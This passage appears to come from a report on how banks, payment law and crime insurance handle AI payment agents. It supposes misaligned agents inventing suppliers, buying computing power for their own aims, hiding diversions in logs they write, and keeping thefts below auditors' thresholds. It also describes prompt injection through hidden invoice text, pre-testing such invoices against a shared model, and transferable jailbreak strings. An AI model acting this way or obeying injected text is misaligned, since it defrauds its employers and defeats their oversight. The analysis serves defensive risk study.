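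Checking the name on the account closes much of the gap that the three-way match leaves. If a criminal's account is in a name other than the supplier's, the check reports a mismatch even when the invoice looks genuine. But an agent reading that result might accept a note claiming that the supplier has changed its name, so a mismatch should stop the payment until an employee has called the supplier. The check would still pass the false cleaning company if someone had opened an account in that company's name.

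| Control | How it works | What it catches from an authorised agent | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheque matching ("positive pay") | The bank compares each cheque with a list of those the company issued | A cheque missing from the list | Any cheque, if the agent writes the list |
| Direct debit block or filter | The bank rejects all debits, or all except those from named companies | A service the agent signed up for using the company's account number | Overcharging by a permitted company |
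| Call-back | The bank phones a person on file and reads out the payee and amount | A payment the agent made with a manager's login | A payment the manager wrongly believes is genuine |
| Second approval in the bank's portal | Another employee approves from a separate login | A payment that employee recognises as wrong | A plausible payment to a false supplier |
| Anomaly score and hold | The bank scores each payment against past ones and pauses the unusual ones | A sudden large payment to a new account | Small, regular payments |

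With positive pay, the company sends the bank a list of the cheques it has issued, giving each one's number and amount and often the payee's name. If a cheque differs from the list, the bank asks the company whether to pay it, usually with a same-day deadline. The company should tell the bank to return the cheque if nobody answers by then. Someone other than the agent should prepare the list.

Direct debits are easy to overlook because limits on outgoing transfers don't cover money that a payee collects. An agent can sign up for a service that bills by direct debit with only the company's account number, which is printed on every cheque. A US business typically has about one banking day to return a debit it didn't authorise, compared with 60 days for a consumer. Blocking debits in advance is therefore much safer than reviewing them afterwards.

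Anomaly scoring may become less effective as more agents make payments. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a law firm's analysis, describes how an agent can fail 3-D Secure, a system that card issuers use to check online purchases. The system can use up to 150 pieces of data, including the buyer's device and typing rhythm. Because an agent runs in a data centre and doesn't type, the issuer may ask for a code sent by text message. The agent can't receive the code, so the purchase fails. To let agents buy things, an issuer has to give device and typing data less weight. It can still use the amount, the payee and the timing, but a misaligned agent can choose all three.

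Figures on how much fraud banks stop are scarce, and none isolate payments by agents. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, reported that banks prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024 while £722 million got through, so they stopped about 67% by value. Customers lost another £451 million through payments that criminals had tricked them into authorising. Banks would probably stop much less than 67% of the money diverted by a company's own agent, because the instruction comes through the proper channel and so looks more like a payment the customer was tricked into authorising.

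### Who bears the loss under US law

Most US business transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Under New York's version (New York State Senate, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*), a payment order belongs to the company if the company authorised it or is bound by it under agency law. An unauthorised order can still count as the company's if the bank and the company agreed on a security procedure, the procedure is "commercially reasonable", and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and acted in good faith.

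Courts judge whether a bank's security procedure is commercially reasonable by looking at the customer's wishes, its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks and customers use. In 2009, thieves took about $589,000 from Patco Construction, a builder in Maine, in six withdrawals that the bank's software had scored as unusually risky. Nobody at the bank acted on the scores, and in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the procedure wasn't commercially reasonable. Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, lost $440,000 in a single fraudulent transfer after declining its bank's offer to require a second approval, and in 2014 a different federal appeals court left that loss with the company. A company that turns down second approval so that its AI agents can pay faster could also have to bear the loss from a fraudulent payment.

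Under the New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, the company can also recover an unauthorised payment if it proves that the order wasn't caused, even indirectly, by anyone it had entrusted with payment duties or by anyone who got access through the company.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
| --- | --- |
| An agent pays a false supplier within its authority | The company |
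| An agent uses a manager's login to exceed its authority | The company, if the bank followed a reasonable procedure |
| The same, but the bank ignored a written instruction to pay only listed accounts | The bank |
| A criminal breaks the bank's security with nothing obtained from the company | The bank, if the company can prove it |

The second row could be disputed because the statute refers to a "person" entrusted with payment duties, and a company might make the unusual argument that an AI agent isn't one. The bank could reply that the employee who gave the agent access indirectly caused the payment. The bank's argument seems stronger, but a court could disagree.

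The third row is more useful to a company because the bank must follow the company's written restrictions on which payments to accept, unless they conflict with their agreement or arrive too late to act on. A rule that agents' logins may pay only accounts on an approved list therefore protects the company even if the bank fails to enforce it.

US law gives businesses little help when the name and account number on a payment don't match. New York's *Misdescription of Beneficiary* statute lets the receiving bank rely on the number unless it knows that the name and number identify different people. The bank has no duty to check. Studco, a building-products company, lost about $559,000 in mismatched payments after a criminal posing as its steel supplier sent new bank details. The receiving credit union's software produced warnings about mismatched names, but nobody routinely reviewed them. In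 2025, an appeals court ruled for the credit union because it hadn't actually known about the mismatch.

### The 2026 fraud-monitoring rules

Many US companies pay suppliers through the automated clearing house (ACH), a network that moves bank payments in batches. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, introduced new fraud-monitoring requirements in two phases, in March and June 2026. The requirements cover the banks at both ends of a payment and every business that sends ACH payments, so the example company has to monitor its agents' payments. Each party needs procedures suited to its risks and must review them at least once a year.

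Receiving banks had no such role before, as Nacha (2026) pointed out when the first phase began. They can now look for warning signs such as an unusually large payment, a run of similar payments, or money arriving in a new or dormant account. If a payment looks suspicious, the bank can delay access to the money or send it back.

The rules target unauthorised payments and those made under "False Pretenses", meaning that someone misrepresented their identity, their authority or who owns an account. A criminal posing as the chair supplier clearly fits this definition. It excludes scams involving fake or non-existent goods and services, and it presumes that a person deceived the payer. It may therefore not cover a payment to a cleaning company that an agent invented by itself, although the receiving bank might still find the account suspicious.

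Nacha's rules don't require anyone to monitor payments before processing them, even though Nacha acknowledges that doing so offers the best chance of stopping fraud. The rules also leave liability under Article 4A unchanged, so a company can't assume that its bank will refund a payment just because better monitoring would have caught it.

### UK and EU rules

The UK protects some victims of payment fraud much better. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse people whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. But among businesses, the scheme covers only those with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, so the example company is far too big to qualify. A business small enough to qualify might still have to argue that it was deceived, even though the false invoice fooled only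 its AI agent.

A larger UK company might rely on an older duty that banks owe their customers. If a bank has reasonable grounds to think that a company's representative is trying to defraud the company, it must inquire before paying. In 2019, the UK Supreme Court held the bank Daiwa liable for about $204 million it had paid on the instructions of the sole shareholder of its customer, Singularis. The warning signs were glaring. An AI agent's $4,900 payment to a cleaner would give a bank no similar reason to ask questions, and it's unsettled whether the duty covers software.

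Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to offer a free check of the payee's name before a transfer. A bank that fails to do the check may have to refund a payment that goes to the wrong account. Businesses can opt out for payments submitted in a batch, which is how payables departments often pay, but a company that lets agents prepare its batches should keep the check. Both UK and EU law let larger businesses waive some of the refund rights that consumers have for unauthorised payments, so the company needs to read its bank contract.

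### How card networks identify agents

Card networks are trying to make agents visible to banks and shops. Visa vets the companies that supply agents, a process it calls "Know Your Agent". According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, it also gives agent purchases distinct identifiers so that banks can apply different risk rules, and issues tokens that work only for a specific agent. The token replaces the card number, so a thief who copies the token from the agent can't simply use it elsewhere.

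Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in late 2025, lets a shop recognise an agent, according to FBT Gibbons. One digital signature shows that Visa has approved the agent, another element links the agent to a known customer, and a third protects the payment details from changes. In April 2026, Visa added agent purchases to its operating rules, which require identity checks and a token. Mastercard was handling agents through programmes such as Agent Pay, and its public transaction rules didn't mention them.

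These measures should stop an unknown agent from using a stolen card, but they do less about an approved agent that buys the wrong thing. Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, said the essential facts are which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy. Umoh, in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, gives the example of an agent that stays within its budget but books a non-refundable flight for the wrong date. The agent would be known, authorized and buying something it was allowed to buy, but it's unclear who should pay for the mistake.

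Banks don't yet treat agents consistently. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan was blocking agents that shopped with card numbers supplied by customers, while agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Purchases through the payments company Stripe succeeded with one-time virtual cards. An agent that one bank refuses may therefore have another way to pay. Card networks earn money from completed purchases, which gives them some reason to approve agents readily.

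### Disputes over agents' purchases

If the agent orders the wrong chairs by card, the company can ask its card issuer for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The issuer picks a reason code, such as fraud or goods not received, and the shop can respond with evidence. According to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, the public dispute guides of Visa and Mastercard have no code for agents' mistakes and no place to submit the instructions the agent received. Visa's rules also require cardholders to acknowledge responsibility in agent purchases.

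The company would probably struggle to use the existing codes. The purchase wasn't fraud in the usual sense, because the company gave the agent the card, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. The issuer can't easily tell who is right. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. One panellist, an enforcement attorney from New York, argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give providers a strong reason to prevent such errors, although they would presumably raise prices to cover some of the cost.

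The volume of agent payments will make disputes harder to resolve. Visa concedes in *Agentic payments from the ground up* that chargeback deadlines and evidence rules assume commerce at human speed, usually with one clear order. If an agent pays a second agent, which pays a third, there is no settled way to undo a payment that went wrong.

### What an outside institution can't see

The bank doesn't know why the company is paying, so it can't tell when a payment goes to a fake cleaning company or buys computing capacity for the agent's own use. The company could send the bank its purchase orders, but these would add little to the check if the agent wrote them.

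Banks can also miss misuse when an agent has valid credentials. JPMorgan told Hong that it blocks outside agents from using customers' login details when it detects them. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes an Axios report that some agents had reached bank accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, though Reuters couldn't immediately verify it. A bank can at least block unfamiliar software in such cases, but a company's own payments agent is authorized to use the account, so the bank has to judge each payment on its details.

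Fast payments also leave banks little time to stop an agent from diverting money. An instant payment in euros must arrive within ten seconds, which is long enough for an automated fraud score but not for a phone call. UK banks may delay a payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Quick action can still recover money from slower payments. In 2023, the FBI's internet crime centre tried to freeze transfers worth $758 million and froze $538 million, or 71%. Victims had to discover and report those frauds quickly, which a company may fail to do if its agent hides the diversion.

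Payments in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value, may not pass through a bank at all. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a system that lets an agent pay a website directly. Its payments settle instantly and have no chargebacks. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but usually only when a government or the police request it. The owner can build limits into the wallet, but Acharya (2025) concedes in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* that an agent could misbehave within its permitted scope even under his proposed cryptographic checks. A company that wants its bank to act as a check therefore shouldn't give its payments agents a stablecoin wallet.

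### Banks' own use of AI

Banks use AI too, so their checks may share some of the agent's weaknesses. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75% of UK financial firms already used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, though few were fully autonomous.

A bank's conventional fraud model learns from past transactions and doesn't read invoices, so a persuasive note has no effect on it. It can therefore be a useful second check even if it misses more bad payments than a language model would. A bank that uses a language model to review held payments could lose that advantage. If its model comes from the same vendor as the company's agent, the same false explanation might mislead both. A criminal could also plant instructions for the bank's model in a payment's reference field.

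Banks have to test their models more thoroughly than most companies do. FBT Gibbons notes that regulated financial institutions must follow rules on managing the risks of their models, while AI companies outside banking generally don't. Those tests may show how often a bank's model fails, but not how often it fails on the same payments as a customer's agent. A company that relies on its bank as a second check should ask whether a language model can release a held payment and, if so, which vendor supplies the model.

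## Crime and fidelity insurance for losses caused by agents

A company that can't recover diverted money from the recipient or the bank may claim on its insurance. Commercial crime policies cover money lost to theft or fraud, and fidelity insurance is the part that covers losses caused by dishonest employees. Simpson Thacher's *New York Court Rules That Financial Institution Bond Does Not Cover Losses* (2025) explains that fidelity cover protects the insured's own property, whereas liability insurance pays for claims that others bring against the insured. A company whose agents send its money to the wrong place therefore needs crime cover, but insurers wrote it with human thieves in mind.

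### What a standard crime policy covers

The Insurance Services Office's *Commercial Crime Policy (Discovery Form)* (2021) is a template that US insurers can adopt or amend. Four of its covers could matter for AI agents.

| Cover | What must happen | Typical case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee theft | An "employee" commits "theft" | A clerk pays a supplier she invented |
| Computer fraud | A fraudulent entry or change in a computer system sends money out "without your knowledge or consent" | A hacker breaks into the payment system |
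| Funds-transfer fraud | The bank pays on an instruction "fraudulently issued by an imposter" | A criminal poses as the company |
| Fraudulent impersonation | The company relies "in good faith" on an imposter | A criminal poses as a supplier with new bank details |

The loss must result "directly" from the event. A company chooses a limit for each cover, and the insurer pays the part of the loss above the deductible, up to that limit. None of the form's exclusions mentions AI.

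### Agents as employees

The form defines an employee as a "natural person", usually one the company pays a salary and has the right to direct and control. An AI agent meets only the requirement about direction and control, so theft by an agent acting alone isn't employee theft under the form. The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) reports that a commercial real estate firm tried to cover its AI agent as a regular employee but had to take a special policy instead.

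Crime and fidelity insurance still covers theft by an employee who uses an agent to steal, even if the company never identifies the employee. But the company has to show that some employee was responsible. If an agent pays a fake supplier and the company can't tell from the logs whether a clerk changed the agent's prompt or the agent invented the supplier by itself, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

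Intent is another difficulty. The form's definition of theft, "the unlawful taking of property to the deprivation of the Insured", doesn't mention intent, but the law usually requires the taker to have meant to steal. A court wouldn't have to decide whether software can intend anything, because the agent already doesn't meet the definition of an employee.

The question is harder to avoid under the computer-fraud cover, since "fraudulent" normally implies that someone meant to deceive. The company could point out that the form's definition for this cover includes events "not committed by any person". The insurer could reply that the same definition applies to covers for lost or destroyed cash, where nobody has to be at fault, and that computer fraud still requires a fraudster.

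### Payments by an authorised system

The computer-fraud cover excludes fraudulent entries by an employee "or other person or entity with authorized access". A company could argue that an AI agent is neither a person nor an entity, and courts often read unclear exclusions in the customer's favour. However, New York's highest court has interpreted very similar wording narrowly. According to Rivkin Radler's *New York's Top Court Rules That Computer Fraud Coverage Applies* (2015), it held that a "fraudulent entry" means unauthorised access, such as hacking, and doesn't include false information from an authorised user. An agent that enters a false invoice through its own account fits the description of an authorised user supplying false information.

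The insurer could also argue that the agent is an "authorized representative" of the company. The form excludes dishonest acts by such representatives from every cover except the fidelity ones, and it doesn't require them to be human. An agent could therefore count as a representative even if it is too unlike a person to count as an employee.

The company has a better claim if the agent broke into a system it wasn't allowed to use. But Morgan Lewis's *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) points out that an agent can cause a loss without any initial unauthorised access.

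Insurers also traditionally exclude losses from "voluntary parting", where a deceived company willingly hands over its property. In the standard form, this exclusion applies only to the covers for theft and robbery inside or outside the company's premises, so it wouldn't block a claim for a bank transfer. But the computer-fraud cover separately excludes losses from anyone acting on a fraudulent instruction to pay, which often has the same effect.

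Three other exclusions would defeat many claims involving agents. The computer-fraud cover doesn't pay for losses from the use of cards, which rules out most misuse of agent cards. It also excludes property given up in a purchase, so an agent that buys computing capacity for itself probably causes no insured loss. The whole policy excludes virtual currency, although PropertyCasualty360's *Fidelity Amendatory Endorsements Part V* (2024) describes an amendment that restores that cover.

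### Court decisions on direct loss

Insurers have often argued that a loss isn't "direct" if the company's own staff sent the money. Two federal appeals courts rejected this argument in July 2018.

In the Second Circuit's *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), criminals made their emails appear to come from a senior member of Medidata, and employees sent them money the same day. The court held that the code disguising the emails was a fraudulent entry of data and that the employees' actions didn't break the link between the fraud and the loss. Medidata kept its award of $5.8 million, including interest. The ruling isn't binding precedent.

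The facts of the Sixth Circuit's *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2018) resemble those of the chair supplier's changed bank details. A criminal posing as a Chinese supplier asked a Michigan manufacturer to send payments to new accounts. The manufacturer had no process for verifying such changes and sent about $834,000. One employee entered each transfer in the bank's portal and another approved it, but the court still found the loss direct because the fraudulent emails had induced all these steps.

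If an agent paid seconds after reading a planted instruction, there would be even fewer steps between the fraud and the loss. The manufacturer's policy also excluded losses from data entered by "a natural person" with authority to use its system. The Sixth Circuit held that this exclusion didn't apply for other reasons, but it also wouldn't apply to data entered by an AI agent, which isn't a natural person.

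The closest precedent for a misaligned agent is less favourable. Pestmaster, a pest-control company, let a payroll firm withdraw money from its account to pay Pestmaster's taxes, and the firm kept the money. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that computer fraud required an unauthorised transfer. An agent with permission to pay suppliers is in much the same position as the payroll firm. If the agent forged an invoice, the company could try to distinguish the case on the ground that the agent used a computer for the deception itself, whereas the Sixth Circuit explained that everything Pestmaster's contractor did by computer was legitimate.

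Insurers have since limited their exposure through more specific wording. In the Fifth Circuit's *Blue Compass RV, L.L.C. v. Twin City Fire Insurance Company* (2026), a company paid $1.25 million to a criminal posing as its builder. Its computer-fraud cover had a $2 million limit, but the policy covered this kind of deception separately, up to $100,000, so the company recovered 8% of its loss.

Carlton Fields' *Seventh Circuit Finds That Fraudulent, Hacker-Directed Employee Transfers Not Covered* describes another 2026 ruling, which left a policyholder with about $4 million of losses. Hackers took over the email account of the company's finance chief and ordered employees to send money. The policy excluded fraudulent instructions emailed "to" the policyholder, and the court held that this included emails between the company's own accounts. An insurer could use the same exclusion if an AI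 agent with access to an executive's email orders a clerk to pay.

No reported decision yet seems to concern a payment that an AI agent made.

### AI exclusions and AI policies

The best-known AI exclusions don't apply to crime policies. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes optional exclusions that the Insurance Services Office introduced in January 2026. They amend general liability policies, which cover matters such as injuries to customers and wouldn't pay for a company's stolen money anyway. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover claims over faulty professional work. If a company sues the vendor of a faulty agent, such an exclusion could leave the vendor without insurance to pay the claim.

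A broker quoted by The Star says some standard policies now contain an "absolute AI exclusion". If a crime policy contained one, the insurer might argue that it excludes even theft by a clerk who used an AI agent to steal. The insurer Chubb advises buyers to check whether an AI-generated output counts as an "instruction" under their crime policy, which could decide a claim where one AI agent instructed another to pay.

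Insurers have also begun to sell AI-specific cover, but much of it is for liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* reports that the voice-agent company ElevenLabs bought a policy for liabilities caused by its agents, including unauthorised actions. Such a policy might pay a customer who successfully sued the agent's vendor. Smart Insurance AI's blog post *AI Agent Liability Insurance in 2026* (2026) reports that the insurance firm Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million for made-up outputs, declining model performance and similar failures. Insurers have published little about what such policies cost.

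The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents currently comes from conventional policies, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers*.

### Three claims for $500,000

Suppose the example company buys the standard form with limits like those in the Blue Compass case. The policy covers up to $2 million for computer fraud and for employee theft, each with a $50,000 deductible, and up to $100,000 for impersonation, with a $25,000 deductible. Twenty of its agents then lose their full monthly allowances of $25,000 each, in a total of 100 payments of $5,000. The last row shows a similar theft by a person for comparison.

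| Cause | Best argument for cover | Main obstacle | Likely payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden text in invoices redirects payments to a criminal | Computer fraud by an outsider | The exclusion for acting on fraudulent instructions | Anywhere from $0 to $450,000 |
| Agents pay 100 invoices twice by mistake | None | Nobody committed theft or fraud | $0 |
| Agents pay suppliers they invented, for their own aims | Computer fraud | The agents had authorised access | Probably $0 |
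| An employee pays suppliers he invented | Employee theft | Proving that an employee did it | $450,000 |

The form defines a computer program as "related electronic instructions, which direct the operation and function of a computer". Text injected into an invoice that makes an agent change a bank account arguably fits that definition. Because the text takes control of the agent, it also resembles hacking more than an ordinary false bill does. The insurer would answer that the company, acting through its agents, followed a fraudulent instruction to pay.

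The impersonation cover probably wouldn't help. It requires the company to make a reasonable effort to verify new bank details, by some means other than email, and to record the result before paying. Agents that obeyed the hidden text would have done neither. If an employee had phoned to check the details and the criminal had fooled them, the insurer would pay $100,000.

Blue Compass's policy defined deception as "the intentional misleading of a person". If the hidden text misled only software, the company could argue that the $100,000 limit doesn't apply and claim under the $2 million computer-fraud cover instead. Replacing a clerk with an agent could therefore increase the payment, if the loss met that cover's terms.

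Crime insurance doesn't cover honest errors, however large. If agents pay suppliers money by mistake, the company would have to ask for it back, and most real suppliers would probably return it or credit it against later bills. A policy that covers poor AI performance might pay for the rest, but a pure liability policy wouldn't, because nobody has a claim against the company.

The company might have to prove what the agents were trying to do, using logs that the agents partly wrote. The policy form requires a detailed, sworn proof of loss within 120 days and doesn't cover the cost of establishing the loss. An investigation as expensive as METR's, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, would cost almost as much as the agents took. Even good evidence that the agents acted deliberately could hurt the claim by making them look like dishonest representatives.

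### Whether insurers could enforce better controls

Insurers can require controls that managers might otherwise skip. For example, a company that ignores the duty to verify new bank details risks losing its impersonation cover. An insurer could also insist on a combined spending cap at the bank, or refuse cover if agents can edit supplier records. The standard form already lets insurers inspect a company's operations and audit its books. But an insurer has little reason to check for misaligned agents if its policy doesn't pay for what they take.

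According to Fortune (2025), AIUC combines a technical standard, independent audits in which testers try to make agents fail, and insurance prices based on how safe each system is. Harbor, a startup, plans to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). An insurer that pays when its monitoring misses a diversion of funds has a strong reason to improve that monitoring.

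Lower premiums would cover the cost of cheap controls more easily than expensive ones. Suppose that each year 2% of companies with weak controls and 0.5% of those with strong controls make a $500,000 claim. The insurer's expected annual cost per company is then $10,000 and $2,500 respectively, so it could offer companies with strong controls a discount of about $7,500. That would cover a $2,000 software rule, but only an eighth of a $60,000 human review.

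Insurers don't yet have the data to set such discounts. With 100 companies in each group, the insurer would expect two claims a year from one group and one every two years from the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, it would expect 20 claims a year and five, a much clearer difference. But few companies let agents make payments, and a new model could make several years of claims data unreliable. Data on cyberattacks may not be a good substitute. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence on AI risk, claims that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents (reported in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

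To price the risk, insurers would need at least the following from each company:

- the number of agents, their limits and how much they actually spend
- the model, version and controls in place at the time of each loss
- every diversion, including blocked attempts and losses below the deductible
- the cause, the time to detection and the amount recovered

Small losses would be especially informative because they could reveal a weakness before it becomes expensive. But under the standard form, companies may not have to report losses well below the deductible. If one of the example company's agents diverted its full allowance for a month, the loss would be only half of the $50,000 deductible. To learn from such cases, an insurer would have to require reports of them and promise not to raise the premium for each one.

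Adding AI agents to the definition of an employee would leave a similar gap. The form combines everything one employee steals into a single loss, but it combines the thefts of several employees only if they collude. If 20 agents each diverted $25,000 without communicating, the insurer could treat the thefts as 20 separate losses, each below the deductible, and pay nothing. An amendment for agents should therefore combine losses that share a cause, such as a model or a prompt.

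It could also adapt the rule that ends cover for an employee once the company learns of that person's dishonesty. For agents, cover could stop for every agent on the same model until someone finds the cause. The company would then have a strong reason to suspend them all, but managers might be discouraged from looking closely at the first suspicious payment.

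## The same fault in many firms at once

An insurer may cover hundreds of companies whose agents run on one model, but each company designs its own controls. Its auditor tests only those controls and compares any errors with that company's profit. An audit firm works for many companies, but it owes each one confidentiality. If it finds the same odd payments at two clients, it can train its staff to look for the pattern, but it usually can't tell the second client about the first.

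This arrangement suits unrelated faults, such as a dishonest clerk in one office, but it can miss a fault that many companies share. Suppose a model update makes agents more likely to pay duplicate invoices, and 1,000 companies each make 1,000 payments of $5,000 a month. If the duplicate rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, a typical company pays three duplicates a month instead of one. It would see three or more in about 8% of months even at the old rate, so it has little reason to suspect the update. Across all the companies, duplicates rise from 1,000 a month to 3,000, which chance couldn't explain, but nobody is adding them up. The extra duplicates come to $10 million a month.

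### How many companies share a model

Few recent public figures show how often companies share a model vendor. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on calling language models from their own software, compared with 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. If each company used one vendor, and vendors' shares of companies matched their shares of spending, two companies picked at random would have about a 28% chance of sharing a vendor. Menlo's estimate covers all uses, not just payments, and it may be out of date, since Menlo had put Anthropic's share at 24% a year earlier.

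The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* reports that three cloud providers supply 73% of financial firms' AI infrastructure. Models were less concentrated in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), where the top three suppliers accounted for 44% of the model suppliers UK firms named. Model concentration matters more for diversion, because a model failure can send payments to the wrong place, while a cloud failure usually stops them.

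### A shared flaw or a vendor's update

There is good evidence that one update can change a model's behaviour everywhere it is used. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering and agreeable. It began withdrawing the update three days later. An agent that became similarly agreeable might accept a supplier's excuse for a missing delivery note.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists this risk in its June 2026 draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft warns that vendors may change the models behind their products without adequate notice, and that going back to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible. It doesn't estimate how often either happens.

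Ordinary software has already failed this way on a large scale. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, uses the case to argue that authorities should expect disruption at many firms at once. Those crashes were obvious within minutes, but an update that made agents slightly worse at spotting duplicates could go unnoticed for months.

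### One invoice sent to many companies

A criminal can write one invoice containing hidden instructions and send it to 1,000 companies for almost nothing. A fraudulent invoice that fools 5% of human clerks would succeed at about 50 companies. Agents that share a model are more likely to all pay or all refuse. If the invoice asks for $4,800 and works on every agent from a vendor with 40% of the companies, the criminal collects $1.92 million, and each company's loss is too small to interest its auditor.

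The attacker can also buy access to the same model, privately test hundreds of versions of the invoice on it, and send only the one that works. Blocked payments can warn a company that an agent is probing its controls, but these tests don't cause any, and only the vendor could notice them.

The same text can defeat models from different vendors. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues wrote strings of characters designed to make open models ignore their safety training, then tried them on closed models. The best of their attacks worked 87.9% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. Those models are now outdated and the researchers weren't attacking payment systems, so the figures mainly show that an attack may transfer well between some vendors' models and badly between others.

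DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. These tests support the first half of the threat, that outsiders can redirect an agent, but they cover only one company. There seems to be no public case yet of criminals using one document to steal from many companies' payments agents.

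A company's own setup would also limit the damage. Even if the invoice fooled all 400 agents, the transfer would fail at any company where a fixed rule checked the account number against the supplier records.

### Agents with similar aims

Agents could also divert money at many companies because training gave them the same aim. They wouldn't need to communicate, because copies of the same model facing the same problem could easily reach the same answer. Each could keep its thefts below its own employer's materiality threshold.

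The evidence for this is much weaker. Nobody has reported a case, and the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did communicate. The nearest evidence is a 2020 economics study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, which found that simple pricing programs in a simulated market learned to charge high prices without exchanging messages. But each program could see and react to the others' prices, whereas a payables agent can't see what agents at other companies are stealing.

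Reid and colleagues warn of failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach", but their framework covers only agents that interact, so it leaves out agents that all do the same thing without interacting.

Agents with shared aims wouldn't necessarily pool their money. If 1,000 groups of agents each rented their own computing capacity, they would have 1,000 small collections of chips. To pool the money, they would have to communicate or independently choose the same destination, such as a cause that all copies of the model favour. This is an obstacle to the worst version of the scenario, though perhaps not a large one for agents that can send messages over the internet.

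### Adding up losses that no auditor reports

Suppose 1,000 firms like the example company each lose $2.4 million a year to their agents, just under the 5% rule of thumb for materiality. Together they lose $2.4 billion a year. If the agents record the money as ordinary expenses, all 1,000 audits could finish without finding a material error.

The companies' combined loss of $2.4 billion is still only 4.8% of their joint profit of $50 billion, but it can buy far more than one company's loss. At the on-demand price, it rents about 70,000 H100s for a year instead of 70, if that many are available. Meta used about 16,000 H100s to train the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024.

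Investors would lose some of their usual protection too. Owning shares in many companies spreads the risk of theft by one clerk or agent, but it doesn't help a fund that owns all 1,000 companies if the agents at every one take 4.8% of the profit.

### Independent and correlated losses

Now suppose instead that each of the 1,000 companies has a 1% chance each year of losing $2.4 million. The average total is $24 million a year however the losses are linked, but the spread around that average varies enormously. With *N* companies, a loss of *L* at each affected company, a probability *p* of loss and a correlation *ρ* between any two companies, the standard deviation of the total is:

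***L* × √(*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*))**

If the losses are independent (*ρ* = 0), the standard deviation is $7.6 million, so in most years the total loss is between $16 million and $32 million. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation to $76 million, and a correlation of 1 raises it to $239 million.

Adding companies makes total losses more predictable only if the companies' losses are independent. Going from 1,000 companies to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of total losses from about 31% of the average to 10% if losses are independent, but leaves it at around 315% if the correlation between companies' losses is 0.1.

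The next table makes the same comparison using vendors. Each vendor has a 1% chance a year of a fault that costs each of its customers $2.4 million, and vendors fail independently. In the first row, each company has its own model.

| Models behind the 1,000 companies | Chance of at least one fault in a year | Loss from one fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 separate models | Almost 100% | $2.4 million |
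| Ten, with equal shares | 9.6% | $240 million |
| Three, with equal shares | 3.0% | $800 million |
| One | 1.0% | $2.4 billion |

With a single model, 99 years out of 100 would pass without a loss. After a few such years, companies and insurers could easily conclude that the risk was close to zero.

### What financial-stability bodies have said

Officials have shifted their attention from individual firms' controls towards the behaviour of the whole financial system. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* said that firms' own risk management, together with regulation of individual firms, could help contain the risks from AI, including agents. By June 2026, Breeden was asking whether the financial system could observe and contain what firms' models do collectively. She warned that trading agents that respond alike to the same trigger could make a market fall faster,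 but she did not measure this effect. The Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents cause herding.

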